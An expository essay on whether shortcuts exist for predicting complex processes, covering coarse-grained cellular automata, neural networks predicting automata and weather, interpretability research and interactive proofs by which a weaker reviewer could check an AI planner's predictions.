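The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched systematically for shortcuts in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) by trying to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest automata. They cut a row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell, using a fixed table such as "black if every cell in the block is black, otherwise white". They then tested whether the resulting row, which is shorter and less detailed, follows a rule of its own.

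There are two ways to get a simplified picture of the future. One is to run the original rule for N steps and then simplify. The other is to simplify the starting row and then run a new rule for one step. A coarse-graining works only if both give the same answer for every possible starting row:

simplify(old rule run for N steps) = new rule run for one step on simplify(starting row)

If this holds for one step of the new rule, it holds for any number of steps. Anyone who wants only the simplified answer can then throw away the details at the start and never compute them. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact agreement.

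A computer can check a candidate simplification completely. After N steps, the state of a block of N cells depends only on the starting states of that block and the blocks on either side, so there are 2³ᴺ cases to try, or 512 for blocks of three cells. The candidate fails if two cases look the same when simplified but lead to different simplified results.

### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 makes a new cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and white otherwise. Its patterns look random, and the rule may be irreducible. We can cut the row into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black.

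As a result, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above. Each of the three lookups has to be 111, 100 or 001. If the first is 100, the second begins with 00, so it must be 001. The third then begins with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 produces a black cell. If the first is 001, the second begins with 01 and fails for the same reason. The first must therefore be 111, which means the other two must be 111 as well. By the same reasoning, five black cells can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

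A block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were all black at the start. In terms of simplified cells, 111 gives black and every other combination gives white, which is rule 128.

Blocks of two don't work with the same kind of table. The row 100001 becomes 1001 and then 11. Its three blocks (10, 00 and 01) all count as white, but the result counts as black. Six white cells also make three white blocks, but their result is white, so the colors of the blocks don't determine the result.

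Rule 128 is easy to predict. Every black region loses one cell at each end per step, so a cell is black after t steps only if it and the t cells on either side were black at the start. This gives a shortcut for rule 146, since one can tell whether a block will be all black a million steps from now without computing any of the steps.

But the shortcut soon predicts that nearly every block will not be all black. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. After three steps, the figure is one in 512. After thirty steps, an all-black block requires 63 consecutive black cells at the start, which has a chance of about one in nine quintillion. The prediction doesn't specify which of the other seven patterns a block will have, so it doesn't help a planner whose plan depends on that.

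### The rules that worked and the rules that didn't

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions of all these with black and white swapped. Rule 154 behaves quite simply, so failure in this search isn't a reliable sign of irreducibility. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspect they failed only because they lacked computing power.

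More computing power has not helped so far. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ patterns, and the table can send each to black or white. Excluding the two tables that ignore their input, there are 254 tables for blocks of three, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, fill in the table one pattern at a time and abandon a branch as soon as the two sides of the condition disagree. With this method they searched all two-colour simplifications up to blocks of seven on a laptop. They found 56 new reductions from one rule to another, all with blocks of five or six. They still found no simplification for the same 16 rules, though nobody has proved that none exists.

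The success rate of 240 out of 256 also overstates how useful the method is. Rule 110 is among the successes, but its reduction to another of the 256 rules is nearly useless. Under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 counts as black and the other 31 five-cell patterns count as white, every simplified row after the start is white. The new rule is therefore rule 0, which turns everything white in one step. Its forecast is always correct, but all we learn from it is that 01010 will not reappear.

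Rule 110 has other simplifications that keep more detail, but they save little. With blocks of twelve cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns, which leaves a simplified automaton with 2,965 kinds of cell that someone still has to run. They describe the saving as a constant reduction in effort at each scale, which irreducibility allows.

There is a general reason to expect some simplification at large scales. A table for how blocks of N cells behave is enormous, but a short program generates it from the original rule, so it is full of regularities. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules have a two-colour simplification. Among random four-colour automata, only about one in 16 million does. From numerical experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. For many of them, though,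 the experiments support only reductions to rule 0, so a shortcut may exist without being useful.

### Many possible simplifications

Physicists usually simplify by averaging or by taking a majority vote. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead tried every possible table for small blocks. Some of the tables that worked are easy to interpret, while others are not what most people would try first.

| Original rule | Cells per block | What the simplified cell records | New rule |
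|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 3 | Whether all three cells are black | 128 |
| 105 | 2 | Whether the two cells match | 150 |
| 184 | 2 | How many of the two cells are black | A rule with three colours |
| 110 | 5 | Whether the pattern is 01010 | 0 |
| 30 | Up to 7 | No workable table found | None |

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. Black cells are cars, and each moves right if the space in front of it is empty. Counting the cars in each block of cells gives a map of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, which is how a traffic planner might describe the road. With larger blocks, a count is not enough, because workable descriptions have to distinguish between some blocks with the same number of cars.

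Rule 105 can be simplified by replacing each pair of neighbouring cells with one cell that records whether the two match. Averaging would lose this information, because it treats a black pair and a white pair as opposites. The simplified cells follow rule 150, which can be predicted with a fast method.

A single rule can also have several simplifications. With blocks of six, rule 146 has one that merges two pairs of patterns and keeps the other 60 distinct. The differences within each pair die out after a few steps, so the discarded detail has no lasting effect. The simplification with blocks of three discards details that can change the pattern over an ever wider area, but those changes never affect which blocks are all black.

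Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of description is partly objective, because the system determines which simplifications work, and partly subjective, because the observer picks one that answers the question at hand. A planner and a reviewer with different questions might therefore need different simplifications, and there may be a workable one for the planner but not for the reviewer. Song and Grochow could see no pattern in which tables work and which don't. Nothing in a machine's search favors a table that a person would find natural, and finding a table doesn't mean the machine can explain it.

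### Whether neural networks can skip steps

Block tables are only one kind of shortcut. A neural network might find a regularity that no block table captures. Researchers have tested this by having networks predict an automaton's later rows without computing the rows in between.

In an early test of this kind, Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. The network was given the first half of a pattern and had to predict the second. Its predictions were basically right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, they were often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small mistakes made everything after them worse. More training helped a little, and Wolfram could not rule out sudden improvements later.

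*Beyond Memorization* (2025) measures how quickly performance falls as a network predicts more steps ahead. It uses rows of 20 cells in which each new cell depends on five cells in the row above, so there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. The network is given ten rows produced by a rule that was not in its training data, and it has to work out the rule and predict a row one to four steps later. A four-layer transformer scored 0.95 for one step ahead, 0.40 for two and under 0.25 for three or four.

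Making the layers wider hardly helped. Adding layers improved accuracy at three steps, up to about twelve layers, but the network still failed at four steps even with sixteen. When the researchers trained it to write out each intermediate row, accuracy was above 90 percent for all four distances. This means the network could apply the rule but had trouble doing so several times in a single pass.

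This is weak evidence about whether shortcuts exist. A cell two steps ahead depends on only nine cells, so for any one rule, a table with 512 entries gives its value immediately. Irreducibility therefore doesn't prevent a shortcut at that distance. The network had to build the equivalent of such a table for an unfamiliar rule, and its training didn't teach it to.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a fixed rule and a much longer jump. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results depended almost entirely on the rule:

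- For rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row. In this rule, each new cell is the opposite of the one above and to its left. After 48 steps the colours have flipped an even number of times, so the answer is the starting row moved 48 places along.
- For rule 30, the models made no progress.
- For rule 54, which mixes regular structures with disorder, the predictions kept improving slowly as the models received more computing power.

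The result for rule 54 is the most encouraging for a planner. Israeli and Goldenfeld had shown that this rule can be reduced to rule 0, but that reduction again predicts nothing of interest. The language models evidently found something more useful, though they couldn't predict the whole row.

In another experiment in the same paper, a transformer learned to predict Rule 30 over a shorter distance, eight steps ahead, as well as possible. It remained noticeably worse at working backwards from the later row to the earlier one. A planner often has to work backwards, because it starts with a desired outcome and looks for an action that would lead to it.

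When the researchers hid h cells of the starting row and asked the model for the row four steps later, the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with h, as expected if the model had to consider all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden cells.

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) tested a four-layer network on rule 110. The network read four unrelated rows of 24 cells and had to give the first cell of each row after 32 steps of the rule. After reading each row, it lost direct access to it and could use only what it had stored in a compressed memory. After training on nearly five billion tokens (units of text), it got all four cells right in about 10 percent of examples, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing.

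Lee and colleagues then let the network pass over each row several times before losing access to it, reusing the same layers. Two passes raised accuracy to about 20 percent, and three or four raised it above 30 percent. The network improved by doing more sequential work rather than by skipping steps. Yet a shortcut certainly exists for rows this short, because a table with the answer for each of the roughly 16.8 million possible rows of 24 cells would fit in two megabytes. A table for rows of 100 cells would need about 10³⁰ entries.

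Networks also do better when they finish each step before starting the next. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tested a diffusion model on grids of eight by eight cells. This type of network starts with noise and gradually refines all eight future frames together. On the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, it got 42.2 percent of the sequences completely right. It got 99.9 percent with the same weights when it finished each frame before beginning the next. The change made little difference on simulated billiards.

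Guo and Liu also show that a high per-cell score can be misleading, since one network predicted 96.3 percent of cells correctly but only 18.9 percent of whole sequences. Even at 99.9 percent accuracy per cell, about two in five sequences of 512 cells would contain an error if the errors were independent. Another network, with only 2,600 parameters, was built to pair each local situation with what followed it, and it predicted every sequence correctly for rules it had never seen. It had learned to simulate the automaton, so it still had to go through every step.

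Most of these networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and their training budgets were small. A larger network might find regularities that they missed. But the results so far suggest that networks exploit whatever regularity a rule has and otherwise have to compute each step. Rule 30 is still the best candidate for a process with no regularity to exploit over long distances.

### Weather

Plans usually depend on things such as weather and prices, for which approximate predictions are often good enough. Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a learned shortcut that works. Conventional forecasting models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics in time steps of a few minutes. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten these simulations on many standard measures.

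*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours from now. It feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes forty passes. This takes less than a minute on a single specialised chip, whereas the conventional forecast needs a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, altitudes and forecast lengths.

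Its successor GenCast produces a set of possible forecasts instead of one. Price and colleagues (2024) reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that GenCast beat the leading conventional system of this kind on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, put a learned model of its own into regular service in February 2025. The centre estimated that its learned model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as a conventional model.

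Nobody has proved that the atmosphere is irreducible, so these models don't refute anything about irreducibility. They still advance step by step, but each step covers much more time and takes much less computation. This reduces the computation only by a constant factor, but that limit would hardly matter to a planner with a thousand plans to compare.

The learned models have weaknesses that matter more for planning than for ordinary forecasts. Models trained to minimise their average error tend to blur forecasts further ahead, which understates extremes. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The model then predicted weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast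 them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, made very small changes to the starting data of a learned weather model. The resulting errors grew much more slowly than in a physical simulation. A reviewer who tests a plan with such a model by changing the starting data slightly could therefore conclude that the outcome is far more certain than it is.

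Building these models also required unusually good data. Their training sets combine decades of measurements from around the world with a physical simulation that fills in the gaps. Economists have nothing comparable, since they have no agreed equations for an economy and far fewer measurements of it.

### Political and economic events

AI systems can also forecast political and economic events without simulating them. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test by Karger and colleagues, collects probabilities from language models and people for events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. The topics include conflicts, elections, share prices and economic statistics. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and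 always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best language model scored 0.101, which was better than the general public's score. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how they compare now.

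Even a model that beats every superforecaster may be of limited use for choosing plans. These tests compare forecasters with one another, and the best one may still do poorly on questions that nobody can answer well. The questions are also mostly about what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted. Suppose a model correctly predicts that towns with more police will have more crime next year. The prediction may be right only because governments send police to places where crime is high. In that case, a planner would be wrong to cut police numbers to reduce crime.

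The forecasts show that a predictor can find useful regularities in human affairs without following each person's decisions. If a model gives accurate probabilities for thousands of ordinary questions, its planner can rely on more than guesses. But there is much less evidence that the model can predict the effects of an unprecedented plan ten years ahead.

### How far approximations go

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue more generally in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that we can learn little from theoretical limits about what an advanced AI will be able to do. They accept that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large for any computer to search. In practice this hardly matters, since programs using rules of thumb already play extremely well with far less computation.

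The limits of complexity theory often apply to exact answers in the worst case. To show that a problem is beyond an AI in practice, a theorist would also have to show that no good approximation exists, and Genewein and colleagues point out that much less is known about the limits of approximation. Similarly, even if someone proved that economies are irreducible, a planner might still be able to predict unemployment to within half a percentage point.

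They add that it may be impossible to know in advance how good an approximation can be, and suggest that for many problems of interest, finding this out may itself be computationally irreducible. They compare this to data compression. A program too short to reproduce a string exactly may still reproduce it with errors, but there is no general way to predict how large those errors will be. A program half the length might be almost perfect or completely useless, and the only way to find out is to run the candidates.

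This makes the argument less helpful to a planner than the chess example suggests. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn how far to trust its approximations. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. A planner reorganising a country's food supply can practise in a simulator, but the simulator is also an approximation, so the first real test may come when the plan is carried out.

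Not every process has a good approximation, either. Cryptographers design functions whose output they believe no efficient method can predict better than guessing, although they haven't proved it. The language models that tried to jump 48 steps of rule 30 didn't get even a few more cells right than chance would, though doing so would have raised their score.

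## Whether a machine's shortcuts can be put in human terms

Learned weather models show that a machine can find a shortcut that no person wrote down. Whether a reviewer can share that shortcut depends on what sharing it means. It could mean having the whole model in a form compact enough to apply to any day's weather, as a physicist applies an equation. It could also mean having only the reasons for one prediction, such as a mass of cold air that will reach the coast by noon, or a rule that works most of the time, such as expecting rain when the pressure drops quickly.

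For someone judging a single plan, the reasons for one prediction could often be enough. A rule that usually works is less useful, because the plan may be one of the exceptions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has made the best-known argument that machines and people will use the same shortcuts. Its premise is that few of a system's details affect anything far away.

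A sealed box may hold 10²² gas molecules. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about their positions, as the disks did on Heninger's pinball table, so an observer outside the box can soon learn almost nothing from details about one molecule. But the number of molecules and their total energy stay the same, and together with the volume they largely determine the pressure. An observer needs only those few numbers to know whether the box will burst. A cleverer observer could hardly do better from a distance, because the other information doesn't reach them.

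The same thing happens when people pass on a message. Suppose each person in a line repeats a yes-or-no answer and gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. After 500 people, the answer is right about 50.002 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Only something that everyone copies perfectly would reach the end of a very long line. Wentworth's Telephone theorem is a general version of this, and *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of the hypothesis, gives a formal proof.

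Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* also uses a gas as an example. In the slides, the calculated contributions of the independent patterns in some data fall from about 598,000 to 121 to 0.19, so a single number summarizes nearly all of the data. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* adds that a good summary can be learned in many places. For example, measuring how fast one patch of a gear is turning is enough to work out how the other patches move.

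The natural abstraction hypothesis, as *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets it out, makes three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything that matters far away.
2. People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

If all three claims are true, a planner's predictive model will consist largely of concepts its reviewer already has, and the last step of the parity argument will be close to correct. But the argument about distance directly supports only the first claim, and the other two need evidence about people and networks.

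The observer's goals may matter as well. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) discusses this idea with Wentworth using the example of pressure, which is no use to someone who wants to track one marked molecule. But according to a reply under a later update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, what information reaches distant places depends more on the universe than on the observer.

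Both points can be right, as they were for the coarse-graining of automata, where the rule determined which simplifications worked and the observer chose among them.

### Human concepts in other networks

Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, *Natural Abstractions* criticized the continued lack of a major empirical test. Wentworth replied that there was plenty of evidence for a rough version, though not all of it was in a form others could assess.

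Other researchers have compared networks directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and three co-authors (listed in Shallow Review's guide *Natural abstractions*), compares the pictures that a vision model treats as similar with the captions that a language model treats as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But even the most closely matched models shared only about 16 percent of each item's nearest neighbours, the items a model treats as most similar to it.

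This agreement may come from shared human culture rather than from the world itself, because the networks were trained on photographs and text, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Networks trained on other kinds of data might learn different concepts.

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for human chess concepts in its network. For each concept, they searched for a direction in the network's internal activity along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. They then tested these directions on new examples, where a random direction would be right about half the time.

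The directions were right 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 percent for the themes in a set of strategic puzzles, and 76 percent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. So a network can arrive at many human concepts without learning from people, which supports the hypothesis. But its version of some concepts may differ from the human one, or be too complicated for a single direction to capture.

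### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict accurately without having learned the concepts people use. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets almost perfectly from geometric patterns, such as the ellipses they follow. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws that also apply to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

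A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

The researchers then trained the network a little more, this time to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already relied on Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

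They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

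That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions may not have contained enough information to infer the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. But this doesn't obviously explain why three of the formulas left out distance.

The researchers looked for a description of the whole model in human terms and didn't find one. They did not test whether a simpler rule, such as Kepler's ellipses, would reproduce most of the network's predictions, or look for the reasons behind any single prediction. A reviewer of a plan that depended on these orbits could also use Newton's law instead of the network. A shortcut that people can't read matters most when they have no other way to predict the same outcome.

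Building human concepts into a network can help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network, designed around Newton's laws of motion, did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. But people had already supplied most of the terms, which they could not do for an economy.

Experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what a network might learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until about 90 percent of their top predictions were legal. They then trained one to reconstruct the board. It often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough of the position to predict legal moves but had lost differences that would matter to a human player.

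Networks trained on the same data can also differ. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks treat different routes to the same position alike, using a simple task about moving along a line of five positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and a transformer scored 0.48, although both always predicted legal moves. This counts against the claim that different kinds of mind converge, at least for networks trained on small artificial tasks.

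### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues also tried to teach people concepts that might be new to them. They looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by examining possible continuations, so the researchers compared the continuation it selected with ones it rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the selected continuation from the rejected ones, and treated that direction as a candidate concept.

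The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions for that concept. It trained on some of these positions and then had to find the final version's moves in others. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues then filtered for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct a concept better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This second filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

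The filter rejected 97.6 percent of the directions, but it tested a network rather than people, and many of the rejected directions may have applied to only one position. The figure therefore doesn't show how much people could learn. Still, the grandmasters saw only a small, carefully selected part of what AlphaZero had learned.

Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and the continuations it had considered. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

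| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero would have chosen. Some players mentioned that move in their comments on the later puzzles but played something else.

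In one puzzle, the natural move was to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero put it on g5 first, so that a pawn would advance to attack it and the bishop could then retreat to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had chosen e3 but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing its calculations. The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

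Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player probably hadn't learned the concept.

The lesson gave the grandmasters the reasons for individual moves, as continuations they could follow, and perhaps a rule that works some of the time. It didn't give them the whole model or put the rules into words, so the players had to work out from examples what the positions had in common. Wolfram expects networks to have millions of concepts that people have no words for. He says that passing a thought from one mind to another is never exact but can become more faithful as more is said. Twelve puzzles is not much, so longer lessons might have taught the players more.

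The students were also among the best chess players in the world. Someone reviewing a power grid plan might need to be equally good at running power grids to learn from a few examples.

### Proofs that use an explanation

The grandmasters' results don't show how much of the network's behaviour a concept explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this for a very small network. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. If researchers understand the procedure, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that the network works.

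Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

Their one-sentence explanation is that the network attends far more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number 10 larger gets more than 200,000 times as much.

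They turned different amounts of this understanding into proofs that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure:

| How the proof works | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure to check fewer inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

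The second proof can skip most inputs because of how these networks combine the numbers they are given. For example, a network must be right about the list 50, 12, 31, 7 if it is right about every input that contains only 50, a final 7 and copies of one other number from the list. By also reusing intermediate results, the proof needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input.

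The third proof is shorter still, but it guarantees a much lower accuracy, even though the network itself is as accurate as before. The guarantee is weaker because the explanation leaves out small details of how the weights work, and the proof has to assume that these details reduce accuracy as much as possible. When several parts of the network each contribute a small error, the proof must also allow for the errors reinforcing one another. In practice they mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why not.

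The one-sentence explanation is a rule that works most of the time, and the proofs show how much a person can guarantee with it. Only the exhaustive check accounted for the whole model, but it explained nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the proof method as a general test of explanations and lists two follow-up papers. Researchers can score an explanation's accuracy by how tight its guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is.

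### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has been trying to find out whether such explanations always exist. It started from what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would assume there was a reason.

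The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logic operations. These circuits take in and produce 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. The striking property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 5, there are 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 32 chance of also ending in five zeros, so about 32 would. The chance that none would is roughly one in 100 trillion. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

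According to the conjecture, a fast checking program exists that takes a circuit and a hint and meets two conditions: every circuit with the property has a reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, and 99 percent of random circuits have no such hint. The hint serves as an explanation, but it is weaker than a proof because the program may accept some circuits that don't have the property. If the 99 percent were raised to 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

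"Reasonably short" means that the hint's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The researchers think the hint may only need to be about as long as the circuit. If the same held for a network with a trillion weights, the hint would be far too long for a person to read. They also say they aren't looking for explanations people can understand. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because another program will use it.

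Such a program could estimate how often a network does something very rare. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding the combined probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. A program that used their independence could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. A person could follow the reasoning in this simple case, but the researchers expect most of the structure in real networks to be much too complicated for a person to follow.

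Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one additional assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for systems that can be compressed but not in general.

Progress on actual networks has been slow. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, describes small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network the researchers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters and handles sequences of three numbers. They put a lot of work into a 432-parameter network, which handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time, but couldn't fully explain it.

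The researchers worked out what some of the trained network's 16 neurons do. One approximately keeps track of the largest number so far, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a particular group. Using the same idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. People can understand this solution, and it helps explain parts of the trained network's behaviour, but the researchers couldn't match most of that network's neurons to it.

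The Alignment Research Center has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that predicts the average output of wide, random networks from their weights significantly better than random testing does. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method can't yet use. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the researchers don't fully understand how to identify and use such structure in even one non-trivial case, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

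Even if a good explanation exists, it may be impossible to find by studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis could explain them. The Center therefore hopes to watch networks during training and record new structure as it forms. A reviewer who received only the planner's finished weights couldn't do this.

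## Whether a reviewer must understand a prediction to check it

A reviewer may be able to check a prediction without an explanation of it. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and see that the answer is right. Similarly, there may be a shortcut for checking the result of a process even when there is none for computing it.

A simulation's result is harder to check than a factorisation, because nothing about the billionth row of rule 30 shows whether it is correct. A reviewer with a comparable machine could re-run the simulation, and one without could ask the planner for a record of every step and check a random sample. But one wrong step can change the result, and a thousand random checks of a trillion steps would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

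Random checks work well when errors are common. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against a list of speaker and room requirements. If the schedule breaks a tenth of them, 44 random checks will find a violation 99 percent of the time. If it breaks only one of 200, reaching the same 99 percent takes 919 random draws, so the organiser might as well check all 200.

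Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error. If the organiser gets each check right 99 percent of the time, and one failed check is enough to reject the schedule, a perfect schedule has only a 37 percent chance of passing a hundred checks. A better method would make a single error in the schedule show up almost everywhere, so that a few checks are enough.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

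In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers random questions from a much weaker verifier. The planner would be the prover and the reviewer would be the verifier. The sum-check protocol is an important building block of these proofs.

Take the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101 in all calculations. The planner claims that the four values of g with x and y set to 0 or 1 add up to 4. The reviewer can test this by evaluating g only once:

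1. The planner leaves x open, adds up g for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, 4X. The reviewer checks that this gives 0 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1, which add up to the claimed 4.
2. The reviewer picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3. The planner's formula gives 12 there, so the planner now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 12.
3. The planner sends g with x fixed at 3, which is 3 + 6Y. The reviewer checks that this gives 3 at Y = 0 and 9 at Y = 1, which add up to 12.
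4. The reviewer picks another random number, say 5. The planner's formula gives 33, and the reviewer works out that g(3, 5) is also 33. The reviewer accepts the claim.

Suppose the planner falsely claims that the total is 5. It can't send 4X, which adds up to 4, so it must send a different line, such as 1 + 3X. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 1. If the reviewer picks 1, the false claim goes undetected. Any other number leaves the planner with a new false claim to prove. If the reviewer picks 3, for example, the planner has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) is 10 when it is really 12. That takes a second false line, which again matches the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the reviewer could pick. The reviewer therefore accepts a false total with a probability of at most 1 − (100/101)², or about 2 percent.

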